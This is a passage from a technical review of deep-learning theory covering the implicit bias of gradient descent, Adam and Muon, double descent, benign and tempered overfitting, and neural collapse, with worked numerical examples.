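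They also prove that training can end only in the direction of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem "minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i". At a KKT point, the weights meet the standard first-order conditions for an optimum. These conditions guarantee the largest possible margin in a linear model but not in a deep network, and Lyu and Li note that one can easily construct examples in which gradient descent ends with a smaller margin. There can be many KKT points, and different random starts may lead to different ones, even after unlimited training.

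The proof covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For ordinary steps, it requires smoother units. It also doesn't cover networks with offsets, because they are not homogeneous. In Lyu and Li's experiments on MNIST, the normalised margin kept rising in these networks too, but slowly. With a constant step size, it was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When Lyu and Li enlarged the steps as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012, at a training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

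### Low rank in factorised matrices

All of these results measure size in the space of the weights, but a rule about the weights can correspond to a very different rule about the function they compute. Matrix completion, the problem of filling in missing entries of a matrix, is an example. Suppose we know three entries of a 2 by 2 matrix, all equal to 1, and want the fourth, z, in the bottom right corner. If gradient descent adjusts the entries directly, starting from zero, z stays at 0 because the loss does not depend on it. If we instead write the matrix as UUᵀ and gradient descent adjusts U, starting very close to zero, z ends close to 1, so the second row nearly matches the first and the matrix is close to rank 1. The two cases use the same loss, data and optimiser, and differ only in the parametrisation.

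A product of matrices like this is a network with linear units, about the simplest deep model available. Gunasekar and colleagues studied it in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017). They found that gradient descent on U tends to reach solutions with a low nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which is often small for matrices of low rank. This happened even when U was large enough to represent every candidate solution and there were too few measurements to recover the true matrix. They conjectured that gradient descent reaches the solution with the minimum nuclear norm as the step size and initial weights both approach zero. With ordinary step sizes and initial weights, it did not always reach that minimum, and both affected which solution it found. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Sensing via Mirror Descent* (2021) notes that researchers later proved the conjecture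 in special cases, such as when the measurement matrices commute.

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019), Arora and colleagues found that the nuclear norm was probably the wrong description. Factorisations consistently outperformed nuclear-norm minimisation in their experiments, which suggests a stronger preference for low rank. They suspected that no simple norm captures this preference and that an explanation has to follow training in detail. Li, Luo and Lyu gave such an explanation for products of two matrices in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020). They showed that, under certain assumptions, gradient flow from an infinitely small start is equivalent to a greedy procedure that increases the rank step by step as the fit requires, and they used it to construct counterexamples to the nuclear-norm conjecture.

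*Implicit Regularization in Deep Tensor Factorization* (2021) describes matrix-completion problems in which all norms go to infinity during training while the effective rank, a continuous measure of rank, goes to its minimum. The 2 by 2 matrix with rows (z, 1) and (1, 0), where z is unknown, shows how low rank and small norms can conflict. Its determinant is −1 for every z, so its rank is never 1, but it gets closer to rank 1 as z grows. At z = 10, its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1. A preference for low rank therefore pushes z upwards without limit, while a preference for small entries would keep z small.

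Low rank therefore describes this bias better than any norm does, but the proofs assume linear units and very small initial weights. They do not show that gradient descent is also biased towards low rank in an image classifier with ReLU units and ordinary random initialisation.

### Other optimisers select other margins

Gradient descent uses the ℓ2 norm, or ordinary length, as its measure of changes to the weights, and it maximises the margin in that same norm. In Soudry and colleagues' experiments, the direction of the weights stayed the same with random batches or with momentum, a running average of past gradients. The direction does change when the optimiser treats weights individually. They report that with AdaGrad, which gives each weight its own step size, the final direction can depend on the starting point and the step size.

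Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers in deep learning, divides the running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. This makes the step roughly the same size for every weight, however large or small its gradient. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that for a linear classifier on separable data, with step sizes that decrease suitably,

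minᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ / ‖w‖∞ → max over ‖v‖∞ ≤ 1 of minᵢ yᵢ v·xᵢ,

where ‖w‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the weights. Adam therefore maximises the margin in the ℓ∞ norm. If the step size decreases like t^(−a) with a below 1, the gap closes at a polynomial rate, much faster than the logarithmic rate of gradient descent.

For the single input (1, 2) with label +1, gradient descent converges to the direction (1, 2). The ℓ∞ rule maximises w₁ + 2w₂ with each weight at most 1 in absolute value, which gives (1, 1). Both classifiers fit the example, but they predict opposite labels for the new input (3, −2), where the first scores −1 and the second scores 1.

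The theorem leaves out a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that practical versions of Adam include to avoid dividing by zero. If training continues long enough, the gradients become much smaller than this constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent. Earlier work that kept the constant found that Adam then converges to the ℓ2 maximum-margin solution. Zhang, Zou and Cao argue that real training rarely lasts that long, so leaving out the constant describes practice better.

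Batch size can also change which solution Adam selects. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) constructed datasets on which Adam converges to the ℓ2 maximum margin when each step uses one example, but would converge to the ℓ∞ maximum margin if each step used the full dataset. Signum, a simpler optimiser that uses only the sign of each averaged gradient, converges to the ℓ∞ maximum margin for any batch size.

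Muon, a newer optimiser popular for training large language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. In its ideal form, it decomposes the gradient matrix as UΣVᵀ, with the singular values in Σ, and moves the weights along UVᵀ, so every singular direction gets a step of the same size. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) proved in *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* that, for linear classifiers with several classes, ideal Muon maximises the margin in the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of the weight matrix.

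Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended both results to networks in which every layer trains. If the direction of the weights converges and the margin stays positive, Adam without its constant ends at a KKT point of the ℓ∞ margin problem, and ideal Muon ends at a KKT point of the margin problem whose norm is the largest spectral norm among the layers. The proofs also require a decreasing step size and smooth units, which excludes ordinary ReLU. Gronich and Vardi then trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest ℓ2 margin, Adam and Signum the largest ℓ∞ margins, and Muon the largest spectral margin. The pattern also held for ReLU units.

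The standard implementation of Muon can behave differently. Computing UVᵀ exactly takes a lot of computation, so the implementation approximates it by dividing the gradient by its length plus a constant ε = 10⁻⁷, then applying a polynomial five times. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that for linear classifiers this version selects the same maximum margin as gradient descent. Once the gradient is much smaller than ε, the input to the polynomial is so small that the polynomial does little more than multiply it by a constant. The update is then nearly a multiple of the gradient, as in gradient descent.

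Wu and colleagues illustrate this with one training example, a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. Gradient descent selects diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while the spectral rule selects equal weights. With ε above zero, practical Muon drifts towards 2 to 1, starting earlier when ε is larger. With ε = 0 and five rounds of the standard polynomial, the ratio is between 5/9 and 3/4, which matches neither rule. They could restore the spectral margin by using a different polynomial and applying it for more rounds as training continues, from 35 at step 1,000 to 63 at step 300,000.

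The proof for practical Muon requires a step size below 10⁻⁹ with the logistic loss, default settings and inputs of length 1. The drift still appeared in experiments with the exponential loss and steps of 0.05, so the condition may be stricter than necessary. Wu and colleagues leave open whether anything similar happens late in the training of large networks. For both Adam and Muon, a constant that has little effect early in training determines the limit, so the limit may poorly describe a network when its training stops.

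### When the selected fit is the wrong one

A definite selection rule does not guarantee a solution that generalises. Suppose that in the two-weight example the true weights are (5, 0), so the second input has no effect. The minimum-norm solution (1, 2) is then wrong about most new inputs, and every run from zero makes the same mistakes. Similarly, when a linear model has enough weights to fit random labels, gradient descent from zero selects the minimum-norm fit, as it does with true labels, but that fit predicts new labels no better than chance.

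Zhang and colleagues found that the same rule can also perform very differently on the same images. With a Gaussian kernel, which compares images pixel by pixel, the minimum-norm fit on CIFAR-10 had a test error of 46%. When they first passed the images through 32,000 random convolutional filters, the error fell to 17%. The rule selects the fit with the smallest norm for a given set of features, so its success depends on those features. They concluded that the minimum norm is only "a very small piece" of the explanation, partly because better features for MNIST produced a fit with a larger norm.

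The usual reply is that the rule works when it suits the problem. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) argues that if a small-norm solution represents reality, a method that selects small norms will find a low-complexity solution and generalise. It compares this with choosing the shortest computer program that reproduces the data. If a short program exists, a number of examples proportional to its length is enough to learn it.

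Hardt and Recht (2021) make the condition more precise in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. They bound the error of the minimum-norm fit using how much the fit changes when one example is added. If the complexity of the fit does not grow quickly with the number of examples n, the bound falls in proportion to 1/n. This helps to separate true labels from random ones. If fixed weights w* produce the labels, then w* fits any number of examples perfectly, so the norm of the minimum-norm fit never exceeds that of w*. Random labels set no such limit, and the norm can keep growing as examples are added.

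These replies explain when a preference for short weights helps, but not why photographs and their labels should satisfy the condition. They also don't settle how much the optimiser contributes in deep networks. If most networks that fit the training data perfectly also generalised well, the optimiser's preference would matter little. Researchers have tested that possibility by sampling networks without gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi say it is an open question when deliberately choosing an optimiser would improve generalisation.

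When labels combine a real pattern with some errors, the weights w* that produce the pattern no longer fit every example. The length of w* is therefore no longer an upper limit on the length of the fit, which must also reproduce the errors. Gradient descent still selects a fit by the same rule, and how much the fitted errors harm predictions on new inputs depends on how the inputs are distributed.

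## When fitting noise spoils predictions and when it does not, 2018 onwards

In least squares, the damage from fitting noise shrinks again once the number of parameters p is well past the number of examples n. The theorem by Belkin and colleagues that gives the error below the threshold also covers the minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent reaches from zero. For p of at least n + 2,

E‖β̂ − β‖² = ‖β‖²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1).

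The second term is the error due to noise. With 100 examples, it is 100σ² at p = 102 but only 0.11σ² at p = 1,000, about the same as with 10 parameters. The smallest singular value of the input matrix is now near √p − √n. At p = 110 this is about 0.5, so the fit doubles the noise in the worst direction. At p = 1,000 it is 21.6, so the fit shrinks the noise in every direction. Hastie and colleagues attribute this shrinking to the number of columns over which the fit can spread a correction. If a single example has p inputs all equal to 1, an error of 1 in its label changes each weight by 1/p, so the weight vector moves a distance of only 1/√p.

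The first term is the bias. The minimum-norm fit can recover only the part of the true parameter vector β that lies in the span of the training inputs, and it sets the rest to zero. On average, the recoverable part accounts for a fraction n/p of ‖β‖². The table gives both terms in units of σ², for n = 100 and ‖β‖² = 5σ².

| Parameters | Noise | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 100 | 0.1 | 100.1 |
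| 110 | 11.1 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 5. With 1,000 parameters, the fit is very insensitive to noise, but its error is barely below 5. Hastie and colleagues show that when ‖β‖² is no larger than σ², and n and p are large, the minimum-norm fit is worse than predicting zero at every p above n. So low sensitivity to noise can't fully explain why large models predict well. The tutorial *Reconsidering Overfitting in the Age of Overparameterized Models* (Frei, Muthukumar and Yang, 2023) distinguishes "harmless interpolation", where a perfect fit does as well as the best regularised one, from good predictions.

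Extra parameters can also reduce the bias if the smaller model leaves out something useful. Belkin and colleagues work through a case with 40 examples and an output that depends on 100 inputs, with ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. Inputs that the model leaves out act as additional noise. With no inputs, the expected squared error on a new example is 1.04. If we add inputs in random order, the error becomes infinite near 40 inputs and falls to 0.67 with all 100. If we instead know which inputs matter most and add them in that order, with squared coefficients that fall like 1/j², the same theorem gives an error of about 0.12 for the best 14 inputs. The large model is therefore the best choice only when we can't tell which inputs are useful.

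In the most favourable case that Hastie and colleagues study, a few hidden quantities determine the output and each input is a noisy measurement of them, so every additional input improves the estimate of those quantities. For natural settings, the error keeps falling as p grows past n, and at large p it is lowest with no penalty on the weights.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed that many kinds of model follow the same curve. As the model grows, the test error falls and then rises, as in the classical U shape, until it peaks near the interpolation threshold and falls again. They called this double descent, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the effect back to about three decades before their work.

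Their cleanest experiment used 10,000 images from MNIST and a network whose fixed first layer computes N random sinusoidal features of the image. They trained only the output weights, using least squares and choosing the minimum-norm solution when N exceeded 10,000. At N = 10,000 the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, the test error eventually fell below the lowest error reached with fewer than 10,000, and the infinitely wide version of the model did best of all. The norm of the weight vector also peaked at N = 10,000 and shrank beyond it.

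Belkin and colleagues argue that a larger model can fit the training data perfectly in more ways, so it can get closer to the smoothest perfect fit. In a one-dimensional example, they fitted ten points with random ReLU features. The weight vector had a length of about 695 with 40 features (after rescaling for their number) and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve fitted with 4,000 features was smoother between the points. A smoother fit improves predictions if the true function is also smooth.

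Networks that train both layers behaved similarly. With 4,000 MNIST images and ten classes, the peak came near 40,000 parameters (about 50 hidden units), or one parameter for each combination of image and class. Random forests, which average many decision trees, also showed two descents, but their size is measured by the number of leaves in a tree up to the threshold and by the number of trees beyond it.

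In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2020) looked for the double descent curve in modern networks. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes one set of experiments, which trained 18-layer residual networks of various widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the training labels deliberately wrong. Training used data augmentation and the Adam optimiser, and ran for up to 4,000 epochs. Test error peaked at about the width where the networks began to fit the wrong labels completely, then fell again in wider networks.

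Nakkiran and colleagues defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches nearly zero training error on average. They conjectured that test error peaks when this number is close to the number of training examples. Widening a network can bring it to this point, but effective model complexity also grows with training time, as *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) notes. A single large network can therefore pass the critical point during one training run, in which case its test error falls, rises and falls again.

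More data can also bring a model to the critical point. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) describes how medium-sized networks trained for a fixed, large number of epochs can perform better with less data. Nakkiran (2019) analysed the linear version in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*. By the formula above, with 200 parameters, going from 100 examples to 190 raises the noise term from 1.01σ² to 21.1σ². The bias falls from 50% to 5% of ‖β‖², but with ‖β‖² = 5σ² the total still rises from 3.5σ² to about 21.4σ². With 400 examples, the noise term is back at 1.01σ².

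The peak matters less in practice than these curves suggest. It is most prominent with added label noise and weakens when training stops early. In Hastie and colleagues' linear model with equal variance in every direction, a fit with a well-tuned penalty on the weights predicts better than the minimum-norm fit at every size and has no peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that such regularisation may explain why studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally find no double descent.

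The number of parameters, which double descent plots show on the horizontal axis, may be a poor measure of complexity in a non-linear model. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) instead measures the effective number of parameters that a trained network uses on a given set of inputs. On CIFAR-10, this number kept rising with network size for the training images, but fell for test images beyond the interpolation threshold. By this measure, networks past the threshold become simpler on unseen images as they grow. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* makes the related point that, among models with similar training error, larger ones can be more compressible. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) also approaches the subject through compression.

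### Where the fitted noise goes

A second descent shows that fitting noise does less harm in a larger model, but the harm may still be significant. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when it becomes negligible. A linear model can fit all the noise in its training data and still approach the best possible error if the inputs have a few directions of high variance, which carry the signal, and very many directions of low variance, which absorb the noise.

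Suppose there are 100 training examples, whose inputs have ten strong directions with variance 1, which determine the output, and 10,000 weak directions with variance 0.001, which have no effect on it. Each input has its own random pattern of small values in the weak directions. The minimum-norm fit can reproduce the error in an example's label by putting weight on that example's pattern. A new input's pattern barely overlaps with the training patterns, so the fitted errors have almost no effect on its prediction.

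*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) uses an approximation for the error of such models. Applied to this example, it gives a noise term of about 0.10σ² in the squared error on new inputs and a bias of about 1% of ‖β‖². A statistician who knew the ten useful directions and used only those would have a noise term of 0.11σ² and no bias. The model with 10,010 parameters does nearly as well, even though it fits every error in the labels.

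This result depends on having many weak directions. If there were only 200, each with variance 0.05, their total variance would be the same. But fingerprints overlap much more in 200 dimensions, so the noise would add about 1.0σ², ten times as much.

Bartlett and colleagues express these conditions with two effective ranks. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. After removing the first k directions, define

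r_k = (Σ λᵢ)/λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ λᵢ)²/(Σ λᵢ²),

with the sums running over i > k. If m directions remain and have equal variance, both ranks equal m. If a few of them dominate, both are smaller. Let k* be the first k for which r_k is at least some constant multiple of n. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds

σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The first part is the error from estimating k* strong directions from n examples, as in ordinary least squares. The second is the error from fitting the remaining noise with the weak directions. If we count the ten strong directions as k*, the two parts are 0.1 and 0.01 with 10,000 weak directions, and 0.1 and 0.5 with 200. Overfitting is benign if both parts and r₀/n go to zero as n grows. The condition on r₀/n limits the total variance of the weak directions. If that variance were too large, the fit would shrink the signal as well as the noise.

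The conditions fail if the signal lies in the weak directions. In the example with 10,000 weak directions, the fit would recover only about 1% of a coefficient in any of them. The conditions also fail if the variances decrease too quickly. If λᵢ = 1/i², for example, R_k is only about 3k, so n/R_k is small only when k is much larger than n, which makes k/n large.

For a fixed distribution of inputs, benign overfitting requires the eigenvalues to decay slowly in a very particular way, such as λᵢ = 1/(i log²i). Mallinar and colleagues call this condition "fragile". It is easier to meet when the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of examples. But collecting more photographs of a given size doesn't increase the number of pixels in each, so it isn't obvious that this easier case applies to image classifiers.

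### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues group learning methods by the value their average error approaches as a noisily labelled training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the best possible value, and catastrophic if it approaches infinity or, in classification, chance level. They introduced the term "tempered" for the cases in between, where the error approaches a constant that is worse than the best possible value but still finite, or better than chance in classification.

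The simplest tempered method is to copy the label of the nearest training example. If 20% of the labels are flipped in an otherwise easy two-class problem, the nearest example has the wrong label 20% of the time, so the classifier is wrong about that often. More data brings the nearest example closer but does not make its label more reliable.

For kernel regression, a linear method on features that a kernel defines, all three outcomes are possible. With kernel eigenvalues λᵢ = i^(−α), where α is above 1, and no penalty, Mallinar and colleagues find that the squared error on new noisy examples tends to

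ασ².

The best possible value is σ², so fitting the noise adds (α − 1)σ². Overfitting is catastrophic when the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as i^(−log i), and any fixed positive penalty makes overfitting benign. These results rely on the same non-rigorous approximation as the fingerprint figures, but simulations with exact power laws agreed with it.

The kernel of a very wide ReLU network has α = (d + 1)/d when the data have d dimensions, so fitting the noise adds σ²/d to the error. With 10-dimensional data, this is 10% of the unavoidable error. The Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues fall much faster, overfits catastrophically. Both kernels fit the data perfectly with minimum norm, each in its own norm, so the difference comes from the features.

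Mallinar and colleagues then trained wide residual networks to tell animals from vehicles on CIFAR-10, fitting all the training labels and varying both the share of flipped labels and the number of images. The test error rose with the share of flipped labels. As the number of images grew, it converged to a curve well above the best possible error but below chance. A ten-class version showed the same pattern. So did a much easier task in which the correct label was always the same, where even slight label noise prevented a three-layer network from learning this constant.

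So fitting wrong labels usually reduces accuracy, and the loss can be large. In these classification experiments, the test error rose by about one percentage point for every additional percentage point of flipped labels, as it would for the nearest-neighbour rule. This suggests that a fitted error extends far enough around its image that, on average, wrong labels affect about as large a share of new images as of the training set. The loss is proportional to the noise, unlike the very sharp rise in error near the least-squares threshold.

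Most of this loss comes late in training. On house-number images of the digits 0 and 1, networks stopped at the best moment approached zero test error as the training set grew, even with many flipped labels, but networks trained to a perfect fit did not. In a regression task with a constant target, the test error quickly came close to its best possible value. It began to rise once the training error fell below the noise level, when the network could improve its fit only by fitting noise. Arpit and colleagues had seen the same order of events in 2017.

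Frei and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from Nakkiran and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, where the largest networks did about as well at the end of training as at the best stopping time. This result is compatible with that of Mallinar and colleagues, because the CIFAR-10 experiments varied the size of the network with 15% label noise, while Mallinar and colleagues increased the size of the dataset and used a range of noise levels. Even if training to the end did little harm in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the classifier would not necessarily approach the best possible error with more data. Mallinar and colleagues used datasets of moderate size at most and left large-scale tests open.

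A later paper, *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024), extended the theory to deep networks. It studied fully connected networks with binary weights that fit a noisy training set perfectly, and proved that overfitting is tempered both for the smallest such network and for one drawn at random from all the perfect fits. The proof puts an upper limit on how much larger a network must be to reproduce the wrong labels as well as the underlying pattern. Unlike earlier results, it does not require the inputs to have very many or very few dimensions. But it does not cover networks trained by gradient descent, because neither way of choosing a network involves training. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) extended the subject beyond classifiers to models that generate data.

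### Whether a wider network is always better

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that with enough label noise, the test loss can rise again at large widths, which they call the final ascent. So the largest network available may not be the best choice, although double descent seems to imply that it is.

They first derived it for a linear network whose first layer has random, fixed weights and whose output layer is trained with a penalty on its squared weights. In the limit they study, where the examples far outnumber the d input dimensions, the part of the error due to noise grows with width towards σ²d/n. Without a penalty, it reaches that level once the width equals d and then stays flat. With the penalty set to 0.5, their formula gives 33% of that level at width d and 90% at width 10d. A penalty of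 fixed size therefore suppresses less of the noise as the network gets wider.

A stronger penalty makes the final ascent more pronounced because it lowers the loss mainly at intermediate widths, so the wide networks look worse by comparison. More data reduces the effect, because the noise term shrinks as 1/n. But when the examples outnumber the input dimensions, this linear network cannot fit the noise exactly at any width, so the theory is about penalised fits, not interpolation.

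The experiments covered two-layer networks on MNIST, and residual networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On subsets containing a fifth of CIFAR-10, with 20% label noise, the loss showed ordinary double descent with a weight decay of 0.0005 and a final ascent with 0.001. On the full dataset, with a weight decay of 0.0005, 40% noise produced a final ascent when the wrong labels depended on the true class but not when they were uniformly random. Class-dependent noise, which probably resembles human error more closely, produced the ascent even at 30%.

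Training methods designed to resist wrong labels strengthened the effect, much as weight decay did. Xue and colleagues saw no final ascent without such a method when they trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10 with 60% random noise, but it appeared with one of these methods on the full dataset at 40% noise. However, many of their curves show test loss, which can get worse while accuracy improves, as it did in Soudry and colleagues' long training run.

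Xue and colleagues also varied the network's density, the fraction of weights that training can change, by removing weights at random before training. Denser networks did better when there was little label noise. The loss was lowest at an intermediate density with 40% noise on CIFAR-10, with 50% on MNIST, and on a set of car photographs with real labelling errors. In the linear theory, halving the density is equivalent to doubling the penalty, but in real networks adjusting the density reached a lower loss than adjusting the weight decay could. When they varied width and density together, the best networks were wide, with only a small fraction of their weights trainable.

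## The 2020 measurements of the final layer across datasets and architectures

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 image classifiers to test whether networks arrange their classes arbitrarily in the final layer, as the scientist imagined in their paper expected. Test error doesn't measure this arrangement, so they tracked how the last-layer features and the classifier's weight vectors changed during training. Across the datasets and architectures, both moved towards the same symmetric arrangement, a process they named neural collapse. It continued well into the terminal phase of training, which begins when the error on the training set reaches zero.

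### Datasets, networks and training

Five of the seven datasets have ten classes: MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (both animals and vehicles). CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. Papyan and colleagues used the same number of training images for every class within each dataset. They did this by cutting MNIST to 5,000 images per class, SVHN to 4,600 and ImageNet to 600, which left less than half of ImageNet's usual training set.

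The 2020 measurements covered three families of convolutional network, each trained on every dataset. VGG networks stack plain convolutional layers, ResNets are residual networks, and DenseNets pass each layer's output to many later layers. The networks were deeper for harder datasets, ranging from 11 to 19 layers for VGG, 18 to 152 for ResNet and 40 to 250 for DenseNet.

Papyan and colleagues trained the networks to minimise cross-entropy, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. They cut the learning rate (the step size) tenfold twice during training. They used no data augmentation or dropout, but they did use weight decay, with a coefficient of 0.0001 on ImageNet and 0.0005 elsewhere, so both weight decay and the optimiser's implicit bias could have favoured one perfect fit over another.

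The 2020 study tried 25 learning rates for each of the 21 pairs of dataset and architecture, or 10 on ImageNet, for a total of 480 networks. It kept only the network with the lowest test error at the last epoch for each pair, so the published measurements describe 21 networks. They cover variation between datasets and architectures, but not between runs that differ only in their random seed. A strong dependence on the seed would be surprising when 21 such different networks approach the same arrangement, but the study gives no figure for it.

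Papyan and colleagues also added no label noise. The only wrong labels were those already in the datasets. These sometimes keep a network from fitting every example, so the researchers counted the terminal phase as starting at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet. The study therefore tests the imagined scientist's conclusion that the final layer is arbitrary, without varying the noise that was supposed to make it so.

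### NC1: the features of each class draw together

At selected epochs, Papyan and colleagues passed the training images through the network and recorded the last-layer features h. They computed the average μ_c of the features in each class c and the global average μ_G. Two matrices then describe how the features spread out:

Σ_W = average over all training images of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ,

Σ_B = average over all classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ.

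Σ_W measures variation within classes, and Σ_B measures variation between them. The first property, NC1 or variability collapse, is that Σ_W → 0 as training continues. In the limit, the network maps every training picture of a cat to one point and every training picture of a ship to another.

A network could make Σ_W small just by shrinking all its features, which would bring the classes closer together as well. Papyan and colleagues therefore measured a ratio,

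Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C,

where C is the number of classes, Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and † marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is not zero and ignores the rest. Suppose there are two classes with means at −1 and 1 on a line, and the images of each class scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ratio is 0.25/1/2 = 0.125. If the standard deviation falls to 0.05, the ratio falls to 0.00125. Multiplying every feature by ten changes neither figure.

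The measured ratio kept falling long after the training error had reached zero. Han, Papyan and Donoho explain in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss* (2022) that NC1 is strictly a claim about this ratio, and that they had written Σ_W → 0 for simplicity. Σ_W never reached zero in their later experiments, so "collapse" describes a trend towards a limit that the networks do not reach.

The ratio also leaves out some within-class variation. With ten classes, the centred class means μ_c − μ_G span at most nine directions, and the pseudoinverse is zero along all others. In a network with 512 features, images of one class could therefore differ along the other 503 directions without affecting the ratio. These differences would not affect the network's decisions either if the classifier's weight vectors lie in the span of the same nine directions, as NC3 implies.

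### NC2: the class means form a simplex

The second property concerns the positions of the class means relative to the global mean. Their lengths become equal and so do the angles between them:

‖μ_c − μ_G‖ − ‖μ_c′ − μ_G‖ → 0 for all c and c′,

cos(μ_c − μ_G, μ_c′ − μ_G) → −1/(C − 1) for all c ≠ c′.

C vectors with equal lengths and this cosine between every pair form a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. With two classes, the vectors point in opposite directions, and with three they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120° apart.

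With four classes, they point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, for example

(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1).

Each of the four vectors has length √3. The dot product of the first two is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and every other pair also gives −1, so the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/3 and the angle is about 109.5°. The four vectors add up to zero, as centred class means must.

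No arrangement with equal angles can spread the vectors further apart. If C vectors of length 1 all have the same cosine between them, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1) × cosine. A squared length cannot be negative, so the cosine cannot be below −1/(C − 1). This limit is −1/9 for ten classes, an angle of about 96.4°, and −1/999 for 1,000 classes, an angle of about 90.06°. Han and colleagues describe the class means as nearly perpendicular when there are many classes.

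Papyan and colleagues tracked NC2 with three numbers: the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average, the standard deviation of the cosines, and the average gap between the cosines and −1/(C − 1). They calculated each number for both the class means and the classifier's weight vectors. All fell towards zero during training.

For the class means, the last number adds little information beyond the other two. Centred means always sum to zero, so once their lengths and angles are equal, their cosine must be exactly −1/(C − 1), by the calculation above. The weight vectors do not have to sum to zero, but the cross-entropy gradient never changes their sum and weight decay shrinks it, so training also pushes them towards the widest possible angle once their lengths and angles are equal.

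Some of the regularity also arises by chance in high dimensions. Ten independent random vectors with 500 coordinates each are nearly equal in length and nearly perpendicular. Subtracting their average turns them into a rough simplex ETF, with cosines that scatter around −1/9 by less than 0.05. A roughly symmetric final layer would therefore be weak evidence on its own. The stronger evidence is that the lengths and angles became more equal during training.

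In the limit of NC2, the network places the average cat exactly as far from the average dog as from the average ship, even though cats look more like dogs than like ships. The arrangement depends only on the number of classes, so it is the same for ten kinds of clothing as for ten digits.

### NC3 and NC4: the classifier matches the means

The class means are averages of features, while the weight vectors w_c of the final classifier are parameters that training adjusts. Two sets of vectors could each form a simplex ETF and still point in unrelated directions. NC3, or self-duality, is that they line up. Let W be the matrix with the weight vectors as its rows and Ṁ the matrix with the centred class means as its columns. Then

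Wᵀ/‖W‖ − Ṁ/‖Ṁ‖ → 0,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Papyan and colleagues measured the squared length of this difference. It is 0 when the two matrices are proportional and 2 when they are perpendicular, and it fell during training.

NC4 describes the decisions that result. According to NC4, picking the class with the highest score w_c·h + b_c comes to the same thing as picking the class with the nearest mean:

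the c with the largest w_c·h + b_c → the c with the smallest ‖h − μ_c‖.

Papyan and colleagues tested NC4 by measuring the share of test images for which the two rules gave different labels, using class means from the training set. This share fell toward zero over training.

That agreement is much better evidence on ImageNet than on MNIST. On MNIST, all three networks misclassify fewer than 0.5% of the test images. If the nearest-mean rule is equally accurate, the two rules must disagree on fewer than 1% of the images, whatever the geometry. On ImageNet, the networks misclassify between 36% and 50% of the test images, so the rules could disagree far more often. The nearest-mean rule reproduces the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

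### Two properties that imply the other two

Papyan and colleagues proved that exact versions of NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 and NC4 if the last layer is the best possible classifier for the features it receives. They gave one proof for squared loss and one for the maximum-margin classifier.

For squared loss, they started from a theorem that Webb and Lowe published in 1990. If the features are fixed and only the last layer trains, the weights and offsets with the lowest squared error are

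W = (1/C) Ṁᵀ Σ_T† and b = (1/C)**1** − Wμ_G,

where **1** is a vector of ones and Σ_T = Σ_W + Σ_B is the total variation of the features. Under NC1, Σ_W is zero, so Σ_T equals Σ_B, which is ṀṀᵀ/C. Substituting this gives W = Ṁᵀ(ṀṀᵀ)†, which is the pseudoinverse of Ṁ.

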